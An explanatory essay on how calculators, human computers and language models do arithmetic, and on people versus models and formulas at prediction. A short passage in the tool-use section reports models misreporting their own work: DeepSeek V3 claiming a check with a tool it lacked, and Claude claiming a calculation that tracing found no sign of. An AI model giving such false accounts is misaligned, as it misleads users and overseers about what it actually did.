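Turing explained digital computers by comparing them with a clerk who works through calculations on paper and must follow a book of rules exactly. The machine has a store, which takes the place of the paper and the rule book. An executive unit carries out single operations, and a control makes sure that the instructions run in the right order. A pocket calculator has simple versions of all three. To multiply 317 by 913, a basic design works roughly as follows:

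1. The user presses 3, 1 and 7. Each key closes a switch, and the circuit writes a matching pattern of electrical signals into the store.
2. The × key stores a code for multiplication.
3. The user presses 9, 1 and 3, which go into a second place in the store.
4. The = key starts a fixed list of instructions. The circuit adds 317 three times, moves one column to the left, adds it once, moves again and adds it nine times. The total is 289,421.
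5. The circuit converts each digit of the total into a pattern of lit segments on the display.

The user chose the problem and decided that multiplication would solve it. If the user types 931 by mistake, the display shows 295,127, and the device cannot detect the error. The circuit works the same way whether 317 is a number of bricks or a number of patients, so the user has to notice if the answer makes no sense. The calculator also doesn't learn. Its instructions are the same after a million calculations as before the first, and a faster circuit would only do more calculations per second.

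Calculators are narrow because their instructions are fixed and their memory is small, since arithmetic circuits can serve many other purposes. Turing pointed out that digital computers are universal: one machine with enough storage, speed and the right program can do the work of any other. This is why Nordhaus could test the same computers on sums, chess and pollution, but someone first had to work out how to turn each task into simple operations. Turing proposed programming a machine to do a human computer's job by asking the person how it is done and translating the answer into instructions.

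Ada Lovelace had made a similar point about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her description is accurate for a pocket calculator, but Turing did not accept it as a limit on all machines, because he expected some to learn.

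### When "computer" was a job

Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" usually meant a person. The historian David Grier traced the occupation to the return of Halley's comet in 1758, according to PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* (2001). From 1767, as Daston recounts, the British *Nautical Almanac* paid people around the country to calculate tables for navigators. For each month's tables, a "computer" and an "anti-computer" did the same work separately, and a "comparer" checked their results against each other.

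The French engineer Gaspard de Prony took the division of labour further in the 1790s, in a project to calculate about 200,000 logarithms. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight others broke them down into simple steps. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did the additions and subtractions, about 1,000 a day, in duplicate to catch errors. Prony's impression, which was not based on measurement, was that the workers he considered least intelligent made the fewest errors. This persuaded Babbage that a machine could take over their work.

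Reliable machines took much longer to arrive, and at first they created work. When the *Nautical Almanac* adopted them around 1930, its superintendent expected one set of tables for the Moon to cost £607 with a rented punched-card machine, against £500 a year by the old method. Staff would have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards. For another table, the office had previously told one man to "do the Moon Transit" and received the finished pages months later. With machines, the same job involved six or seven people and 100 or more sets of instructions. Preparing work for the machines took 20 to 30% of the calculation. The new methods were still at least 20% cheaper overall, partly because the office replaced highly paid experts with young women on low wages.

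The machines also left people with much of the tedium. A French study of 1931 found that operators of railway accounting machines had to go through 16 steps for each calculation, concentrating throughout. People still had to plan the work, enter the figures and check the results. But calculation lost its prestige. Early in the nineteenth century, people took a child's gift for mental arithmetic as a sign of mathematical genius, but by the end of the century, according to Daston, such children were performing in vaudeville.

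The best-known human computers worked at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, which later became part of NASA. McLennan and Gainer (2012), in *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*, describe how the laboratory started with a pool of five women in 1935 and had trained about 400 by 1946. The women read pressure measurements from photographs of wind-tunnel tests, ran the calculations and plotted the results for the engineers. They already had desk calculators that could multiply and find square roots, so machines were doing much of the arithmetic while the occupation was still growing.

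Electronic computers eventually replaced most of the remaining calculation by hand, but they needed programmers. A US Army project employed 80 women to calculate the paths of shells, and in 1945 six of them became the programmers of the Army's new electronic computer, ENIAC. According to Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?*, the title "computer" passed to the machine and its operator became a programmer.

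At Langley, Dorothy Vaughan managed the segregated section of Black women computers. When falling demand for their work put their jobs at risk, she moved to a division that used electronic machines and became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*. Christine Darden, who joined Langley as a computer in 1967, transferred to sonic boom research after five years without promotion and became an engineer. Historians chose to record these careers, and they may not be typical. Most of Langley's computers had degrees, so moving into programming or engineering would have been easier for them than for a clerk who had only added columns of figures.

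## Why an AI that runs on a computer can still be poor at arithmetic

Computers have taken over calculation so completely that many people expect any AI running on one to excel at it. *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?*, a discussion on LessWrong, opens with a post whose author calls this belief "profoundly strange". He or she notes that people usually imagine an AI instantly multiplying five-digit numbers and beating the best humans at chess, simply because existing computers can do both.

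A computer's processor multiplies reliably, but the program running on it determines which numbers it multiplies and what they represent. Engineers design a pocket calculator to work on the numbers the user enters. A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and multiplies by nearly all of them each time it produces a token. It therefore does billions of multiplications to answer "36 + 59", but the processor never receives an instruction to add 36 and 59.

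Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 98.0% right. Two older models of similar size, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, got 80.5% and 77.2%. The processor carried out the model's internal multiplications correctly even when the model's answer was wrong, so the errors came from the learned program. Moravec describes the brain similarly, as tens of billions of neurons that together produce about one digit a second.

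The LessWrong post suggested that people's poor arithmetic had little to do with neurons themselves. People learn arithmetic by adapting mental systems for seeing and speaking, and a machine that learned other skills first might acquire it in a similarly roundabout way. One commenter noted that the neural networks of the time were poor at addition, and another replied that they could still become much better at it than humans. Several people thought the problem trivial because someone could connect the AI to a calculator. Language models have since provided a test of all these predictions.

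### How a language model adds two numbers

A language model first splits text into tokens. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left and puts any remaining one or two in their own token. Turing's sum, 34957 + 70764, therefore reaches the model as 349 and 57, plus 707 and 64. The answer, 105721, splits into 105 and 721. The tokens don't line up by column, since 57 covers only the tens and units while 721 also covers the hundreds. Google's Gemma 3 avoids this by giving every digit its own token.

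The model then converts each token into a long list of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these lists place the numbers from 0 to 99 along a helix, shaped like a coiled spring. One part of the list grows steadily with the number. Other parts trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On a circle with period T, the number a is at the point (cos 2πa/T, sin 2πa/T). A number's position on the circle with period 10 therefore gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 gives whether it is odd or even.

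To add 36 and 59, the model combines rotations, a method Kantamneni and Tegmark call the "Clock" algorithm. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the two rotations add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the early and middle layers bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 combine them, and the last layers use the result to predict the next token.

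To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum, replaced its internal record of the first number with a helix fitted to a different number, and measured how far the answer shifted towards the sum with the new number. The fitted helix had nearly as much effect as the model's own record of the new number, but it did less well on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues, whom they cite, instead attribute arithmetic in such models to many rules of thumb in individual neurons rather than a single algorithm. The two accounts may overlap, because a rule such as "the answer is even" could be read off one of the circles.

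Similar machinery seems to handle sums that don't look like arithmetic, such as working out which month comes six months after August. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also uses circles.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The model did not use the school method of carrying a 1 from one column to the next.

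When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it because text contains no instructions for adding inside a neural network. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it actually worked. But the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even for short questions.

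### Why longer sums go wrong

An estimate of the sum and its last digit are enough to work out 36 + 59, but not the sum of two 50-digit numbers. Bie and colleagues gave six models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of numbers to add, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and told them to write only the answer. Every model working without code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

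Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% from GPT-5. One is lining the numbers up wrongly. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,679,006. GPT-5 mostly made this kind of mistake, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left over.

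The second kind of mistake involves carrying. Bie and colleagues found that most such mistakes happened next to columns adding up to 9 or 10, where a small error changes whether there is a carry. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to compute the carries before it reaches the columns that produce them. Changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer: 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000. People avoid this difficulty by working from right to left.

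These carrying mistakes were largely independent, so if a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula describes a person's errors in a long calculation. About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, it will get the whole sum right 86% of the time. Unlike a calculator, which follows a rule that works for every column, these models seem to work out each carry afresh, with a small chance of error.

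### Why models fail to learn long multiplication

Multiplication is harder because a single digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. Suppose aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counting from the right and starting at zero. The products that belong in column k add up to:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

Adding the carry from the previous column gives a running sum. Its last digit goes into the answer and the rest carries over. In 317 × 913, the hundreds column is 7 × 9 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 73, plus a carry of 1, which makes 74. The 4 goes into the answer and the 7 carries to the next column.

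In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on about 80,000 products of four-digit numbers. When they showed it only problems and answers, it got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer, which depend on few pairs of digits or are easy to estimate, but never the four in the middle. A network with six times as many layers did no better.

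Either of two changes to the training fixed this. In one, Bai and colleagues started with the calculation steps written out, then removed a few more in each round until only the problem and answer remained. The resulting model got every test problem right without writing any steps. In the other, they trained the network to predict both the next digit and the running sum for that digit's column, such as the 74 above. Accuracy rose to 99%, with no written steps at any stage.

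Bai and colleagues found that the first layer of the successful models multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products, and the second layer retrieved the ones needed for each column. The network was therefore capable of multiplying correctly, but ordinary training got stuck at a partial solution.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this diagnosis. It attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line, which separates digits that the calculation must combine. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. On either account, the obstacle was what the training rewarded or how it presented the numbers, so more computing power alone would not have solved the problem.

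Models that never find the full method often still get part of the answer right. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, allowing only an immediate answer. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This is what one would expect if the model had kept track of the answer's size and whether the digit was odd or even, but lost the exact digit. The pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so different models probably rely on different shortcuts.

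AI models that get arithmetic wrong have usually read the question correctly. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) presented the same 10,000 problems as text, images and, where possible, speech. Models recognised the numbers more than 99% of the time in every form, but their accuracy at multiplying fell steeply as the number of digits grew, and was often close to zero on problems larger than five digits by five digits. The two models examined most closely favoured splitting a number into parts, such as working out 47 × 36 as 40 × 36 plus 7 × 36. Extra training in any one method made them less accurate.

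### Accuracy with and without written steps

The weakness was well known by 2023, when *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues, used long multiplication to test whether transformers can combine many simple steps. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers. The newer o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out steps before it answers, coped only with numbers of up to nine digits.

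Models that answer immediately have improved but still make mistakes with fairly small numbers. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, told GPT-5.2 to reply with only a whole number and looked for the smallest multiplication it got wrong. It got all of the nearly 16,000 products up to 126 × 126 right, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. Few people could do as well in their heads. But the same model can write code to simulate the flow of fluids, and we would expect a person who could do that to get 127 × 82 right on paper. Smaller models make mistakes with even smaller numbers. Gemma 4 E2B, one of the models Bolton and colleagues tested, got 40% of two-digit multiplications right and 2.6% of three-digit ones.

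Models do arithmetic much better when they write out the steps. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) tested 67 models on seven multiplication questions, five times each, and none solved the hardest, which involved two nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The comparison is imperfect because the program that marked the original test had the wrong answer to the nine-digit question. The program was written in JavaScript, which had rounded the 18-digit answer, so ordinary software can also get arithmetic wrong on hardware that works perfectly.

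*Sketchpad* (November 2026) reports much stronger results. With reasoning set to high, four of the five models below got every product right at each length tested from 2 to 20 digits. Each length had 20 problems, and the table shows how many each model got right at the longest length.

| Model | Sums of 1,000-digit numbers | Products of 20-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17 | 20 |
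| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 3 |

A short program would have got all the sums right, so the models were probably working them out in writing. If so, it is fair to compare them with a person who has pencil and paper but no calculator. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit multiplications. Someone who gets one in a thousand of these wrong would have about a two in three chance of getting the final answer right, and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting 20 such answers right in a row. The best language models are now more accurate than people at long multiplication, as one of the LessWrong commenters expected of neural networks.

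Language models are also very inefficient at arithmetic. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models with reasoning used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports an average of 2,702 tokens per attempt for ordinary sums of numbers with one to ten digits. At 100 tokens a second, an assumed but plausible speed, that takes 27 seconds, while Nordhaus's standard person adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds. The LessWrong post's claim that a digital mind might do arithmetic in a slow and convoluted way was therefore right, even though the answers are now usually correct.

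### Handing the sum to a calculator

A language model can avoid nearly all of this work by using a tool. The developer's instructions tell the model that it can run code. If a user asks for 317 × 913, the model writes a line such as "print(317*913)" in a format that marks it as code. The software around the model pauses the model, runs the line and adds the result, 289421, to the text the model is reading. The model then copies the number into its answer. With the tool, the processor multiplies the user's actual numbers, as it would in a calculator.

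Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code. With code, it was close to perfect at every length up to 100 digits, and its few errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. Sato adds that a model may not use a tool for small numbers, or may skip it to save space in a long piece of reasoning. A mistake there can make everything after it wrong, as a wrong digit did in Shanks's calculation of π.

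Models have also reported using tools they did not have. When sanand0 tested DeepSeek V3, it wrote that it had checked its work with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist. Similarly, when Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but Anthropic found no sign of one when it traced the model's internal steps. Users who want exact arithmetic should therefore check that the code ran.

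### The objection that humans have calculators too

Several people in the LessWrong discussion dismissed the problem because an AI can use a calculator. One participant replied that humans can use calculators too, so the AI gains no natural advantage beyond a faster connection to the calculator, which would be like typing faster.

This objection is correct about accuracy, since a person with a calculator is about as reliable as a model with a code tool. An AI's ability to do exact arithmetic with a tool is therefore not evidence that it is better than people with the same tool.

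A model's faster connection to a calculator saves only a few seconds on a short sum, but it matters more when the numbers are long. To multiply two 1,000-digit numbers from a printed page, a person must first enter 2,000 digits. At about 10 bits per second, the rate Zheng and Meister calculated for a typist, a person can enter about three random digits a second, so this takes 11 minutes. A model that writes three digits per token at 100 tokens a second needs about 7 seconds. In both cases, the calculator then does the multiplication in a few millionths of a second. The model is therefore about 100 times as fast as the person, which is far less than the calculator's trillionfold advantage over a person working by hand. If the numbers are already in a file, a person who can program can multiply them with a line or two of code, and most of the gap disappears.

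The model's advantage over a person with a calculator grows again when a task mixes many small calculations with judgement, as in checking every figure in a long financial report. The person has to stop reading, key in the numbers and find their place again, perhaps hundreds of times. The model can call a calculator as it reasons, using a few dozen tokens each time instead of the thousands it would need to write out the steps. But a spreadsheet could do much of the person's work, so the model's advantage depends on how hard the calculations are to set up in advance.

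In another reply on LessWrong, a commenter wrote that a calculator "would, for practical purposes, be part of the AI". A tool can reasonably be counted as part of the system if it is available whenever the system works and the system itself decides when to use it. Code execution built into a commercial chatbot meets this test, but a calculator that a user operates after reading the chatbot's answer does not. By the same test, the phone in most people's pockets is almost part of the person, except in an exam that bans phones. Whichever rule one chooses, consistency requires applying it to both people and AI, as Burnell and colleagues' insistence on equal tools implies.

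It can be hard to tell from a test how a model reached its answers. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be relying on tools. A score of 100% could therefore come from a learned method, thousands of tokens of written steps, or one line of code. The difference matters to a customer who needs the right answer mainly because of cost, but a researcher studying what the model has learned needs to know which method it used.

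General ability evidently does not guarantee exact arithmetic. In 2025, companies whose models had won medals at international mathematics competitions were still releasing models that got long sums wrong, and the fix for four-digit multiplication was a change in training aimed at that one task. But a model that can write code, follow a long procedure and recognise when a sum is needed can get exact answers without having learned to do the arithmetic itself. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly, but its user must decide what to calculate. A model with a calculator can make some of those decisions, though it may still choose the wrong sum.

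## Prediction tasks at which small models and simple formulas beat people

People are worse at predicting the next token of a text than language models that are far too small to write a good essay. The models are trained to do this, but people also have a lifetime of practice at something similar, since they read, listen and finish each other's sentences. Simple formulas often outdo experts at forecasting how students and patients will fare, and image-recognition programs can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had never learned to do.

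### Guessing the next token

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people with an online game. The 60 players, who earned $30 an hour, were staff and advisers of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research and members of a Facebook group. Each player was given a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the most likely next token, then saw the correct one before guessing the next.

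The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, got 56% right on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, did better than every player. Practice made no clear difference. The seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

The experiment first appeared in a LessWrong post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, with slightly different results. In the post, GPT-3's accuracy was 49%, and one player, who made only 70 guesses, beat a different model with 125 million parameters. People still clearly lost on average. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues that used a podcast transcript. In that experiment, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, and GPT-2's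 guesses were right 36% of the time.

### Estimating perplexity from comparisons

A language model does more than pick a favourite token. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training pushes it to give a high one to the token that actually follows. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text with N tokens, then:

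L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(yᵢ)

perplexity = 2ᴸ

If a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, then L = (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Overconfidence raises it sharply, because a token that was given a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits to the sum when it occurs.

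Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token, so Shlegeris and colleagues inferred them from a second game, with 54 participants:

1. The player read the beginning of a web page, up to 120 tokens, and saw two candidates for the next token. One was the real token and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters.
2. The player chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first candidate was the real one. An answer of 80% means that the player considers it four times as likely as the other.
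3. Probabilities add up to 1, so these ratios are enough to recover the probability of the real token. If r(x, y) is how likely the player considers token x relative to the real token y, then y has probability 1 / Σ r(x, y), where the sum covers the whole vocabulary, including y itself.

For example, if there were only three possible tokens, and the player considered one of the others half as likely as the real one and the other a quarter as likely, the real one would have a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 57%.

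With the full vocabulary, the sum would take about 50,000 comparisons for each token, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated it from about ten candidates per text. They sampled the candidates from GPT-2 small, divided each ratio by the probability of sampling that candidate, and averaged the results. Because they pooled answers from different people, they also had to assume that everyone would give the same probabilities. Players knew that a model had supplied the false candidate and could have tried to spot its style, so the researchers used a scoring rule that rewarded players most for reporting their own ratio anyway.

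People's perplexity, estimated from the 1,640 comparisons, was higher (worse) than GPT-2 small's. The LessWrong post reported that people also did worse than a two-layer toy model, but the revised paper limits its conclusion to models about the size of GPT-2 small or larger.

This contradicted a widely cited presentation, which put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, making people appear well ahead. The 12 came from a study in which people rated how human sentences looked. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings given to weak language models' sentences and extended it far beyond the data to reach a "human" score. Shlegeris and colleagues reject that method, with good reason, because nobody in the study predicted any words.

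In about 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. That corresponds to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, which is lower than the players' result. A commenter on the post pointed out that Shannon used people's guesses to estimate how predictable English is for an ideal predictor, not to measure how well people predict it. A later experiment, in which people bet money on the next character, gave a higher figure, in line with the players' perplexity.

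### Predicting better and writing worse

GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than people do, so some readers were surprised that it beat people at prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing takes only one reasonable continuation, whereas prediction requires the right probability for every plausible one. One player described guessing "drive" where the author had written "dedication", and "deserved" instead of "earned". Those guesses would have been fine in an essay, but they counted as errors in the game. A model has to use part of its limited capacity to predict word choices, punctuation and habits of phrasing that hardly affect whether a text makes sense.

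A model can also be good at predicting text but bad at writing it. A story fails if its last page contradicts its first, but most of the tokens on the last page can be predicted without remembering the first. A small model can therefore predict well on average by knowing which words usually go together, even if it loses track of the plot. In 2022, low perplexity was poor evidence of good writing, but the gap between the two skills narrowed as models grew, and current models write fluently.

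### Whether the contest was fair

Players had little experience with tokens, which can break words in odd places. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this was due to the fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict far better than people do. Roger, who ran this analysis during peer review, wrote under the LessWrong post that the original results were "slightly overstated". He was now less sure that people lose to GPT-2 small, but still confident that they lose badly to the smallest models in practical use, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters.

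Scores in the second game also depend on calibration, meaning that events a person calls 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and all had to choose from 11 fixed values. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that poor calibration explains part of the high human perplexity. They checked the effect of the fixed values by rounding the models' answers in the same way, and people still did worse. Players gave no probabilities in the first game, so calibration cannot explain the result there.

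A commenter on the post fairly objected that the human opponents of AlphaGo, the Go program, had trained for years and were the best of a large population, while the token guessers had at most a few hours of practice. Shlegeris and colleagues think that with enough practice some people might beat the smaller models, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat substantially larger ones. Nobody has tested this, so it remains a judgement.

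Another commenter argued that the brain may make very good word predictions that people can't consciously access. On this view, the word-prediction game tests people on a new and clumsy task, and GPT-3 would also fail if it had to look at a screen and operate a mouse. Others replied that AlphaGo would struggle too if it had to see the board and move the stones, yet people still call it superhuman at Go. That reply settles who is better at the game but doesn't show how well the brain predicts words.

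Reading speed can test whether people predict words better than their explicit guesses suggest, because people read predictable words faster. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, compared many language models with records of how long people spent on each word. Up to a point, models that predicted text more accurately also matched reading times better. Further improvement made the match worse, because words were much more predictable to the models than to readers. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), this happens whether the improvement comes from more parameters or more training data. If readers were unconsciously predicting as well as the best models, the match should not have worsened. People might still make predictions that don't affect their reading speed, but the evidence favours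 a real human weakness.

Oh and Linzen attribute the gap to memory. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A reader who never learned where Elvis Presley was born cannot predict "Tupelo", and larger models' advantage over readers is especially large for proper names. Models also have access to all of the preceding text. When a passage repeats, they assign its words probabilities close to 1, while people predict the repeated words less accurately.

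Human guesses about the next word are less accurate than a language model's, and they also differ in other ways. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed with a word by at least 100 people. Where three in four people gave the same word, a model with 2.8 billion parameters gave it a probability of only about one in four. Larger models came closer to people's answers, although the probabilities they give to the words that actually appear in a text tend to match human reading times less well.

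### Combining evidence by formula

People fall behind at prediction even when they have all the relevant facts in front of them, so memory for facts can't be the whole explanation for their weakness. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical and statistical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, as *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines it, a person considers the information and reaches a judgement, sometimes after discussing it with colleagues. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the same kind of information into an answer. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) reports that Meehl found the evidence strongly favoured the equation and defended the comparison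 against critics who considered it artificial.

The largest test of that conclusion is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical judgement did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the analysis most favourable to formulas, they did better in 64 studies, clinical judgement did better in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. The typical advantage is therefore modest, and much smaller than a calculator's advantage at arithmetic, but a formula that only ties with an expert is still far cheaper to use.

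The formulas can be very crude. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described a formula for predicting how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate its graduate students a few years after admission. It gave equal weight to each student's admission test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Its correlation with the later ratings was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though that figure covers only 23 of the 111 students.

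Test scores run into the hundreds and grades only up to 4, so an equal-weight formula first converts each number into its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, a unit of typical spread. Dawes gives the example of two applicants, one with a test score of 750 and grades of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. If the average score is 650 with a standard deviation of 100, and the average grade is 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first applicant gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gets 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the second ranks higher. Few committee members know these averages and spreads, let alone apply them the same way to every file.

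Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared five ways of making a prediction across five studies. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcome.

| Predicted outcome | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
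| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The second column of results comes from formulas that researchers fitted to the judges' own predictions, without using the true outcomes. On average, these formulas beat the judges in all five studies. People apply their own rules inconsistently and are swayed by context or irrelevant details, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts.

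The results with random weights show that consistency matters more than the judges' views on which facts deserve most weight. For each study, Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each factor so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. On average these formulas did about as well as the ones that imitated the judges. Most reasonable weightings produce similar rankings. Even if X and Y are unrelated factors with the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones on new cases because they pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimated that avoiding this takes 15 or 20 past cases for each factor.

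The ellipse study tests whether feedback would solve the problem. Participants estimated the value of an ellipse from its size, shape and greyness, and were told the correct value after each attempt. Their estimates correlated well with the true values (0.84), but a formula that simply added the three features with equal weights reached 0.97, even though the experimenters had calculated the values by multiplying factors together instead of adding them.

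Choosing better judges helps less than one might expect. In the psychiatric study, 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists beat the formula with equal weights, and none beat the one with fitted weights. In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years and were right about 74% of the time on average. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time. Nine officers did better than that and three equalled it.

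Dawes's best-known formula predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. In a study of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, compared with 2 of the 30 happy ones. Later studies found correlations of 0.40 and 0.81 between the formula's result and happiness. The 0.81 is probably too high, because participants in that study rated their happiness after counting, and one decided to divorce as a result of the counting. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore advises asking couples about their relationship before they start to count.

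These formulas depend on people to choose their variables. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease (a cancer), recorded specific features, and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that used the recorded features did.

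### The broken leg

Experts can notice rare, decisive facts that a formula ignores. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard it. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group statistics to individuals at all. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so.

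Allport was right that a better-informed person could arrive at a different figure, but that person has to know something that really does separate this delinquent from the others. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 70% of the time. An expert who reverses some of its predictions improves on its record only if more than half of those predictions were wrong, compared with the formula's usual 30%. A broken leg is easily strong enough evidence to justify a reversal, but an impression from an interview may not be.

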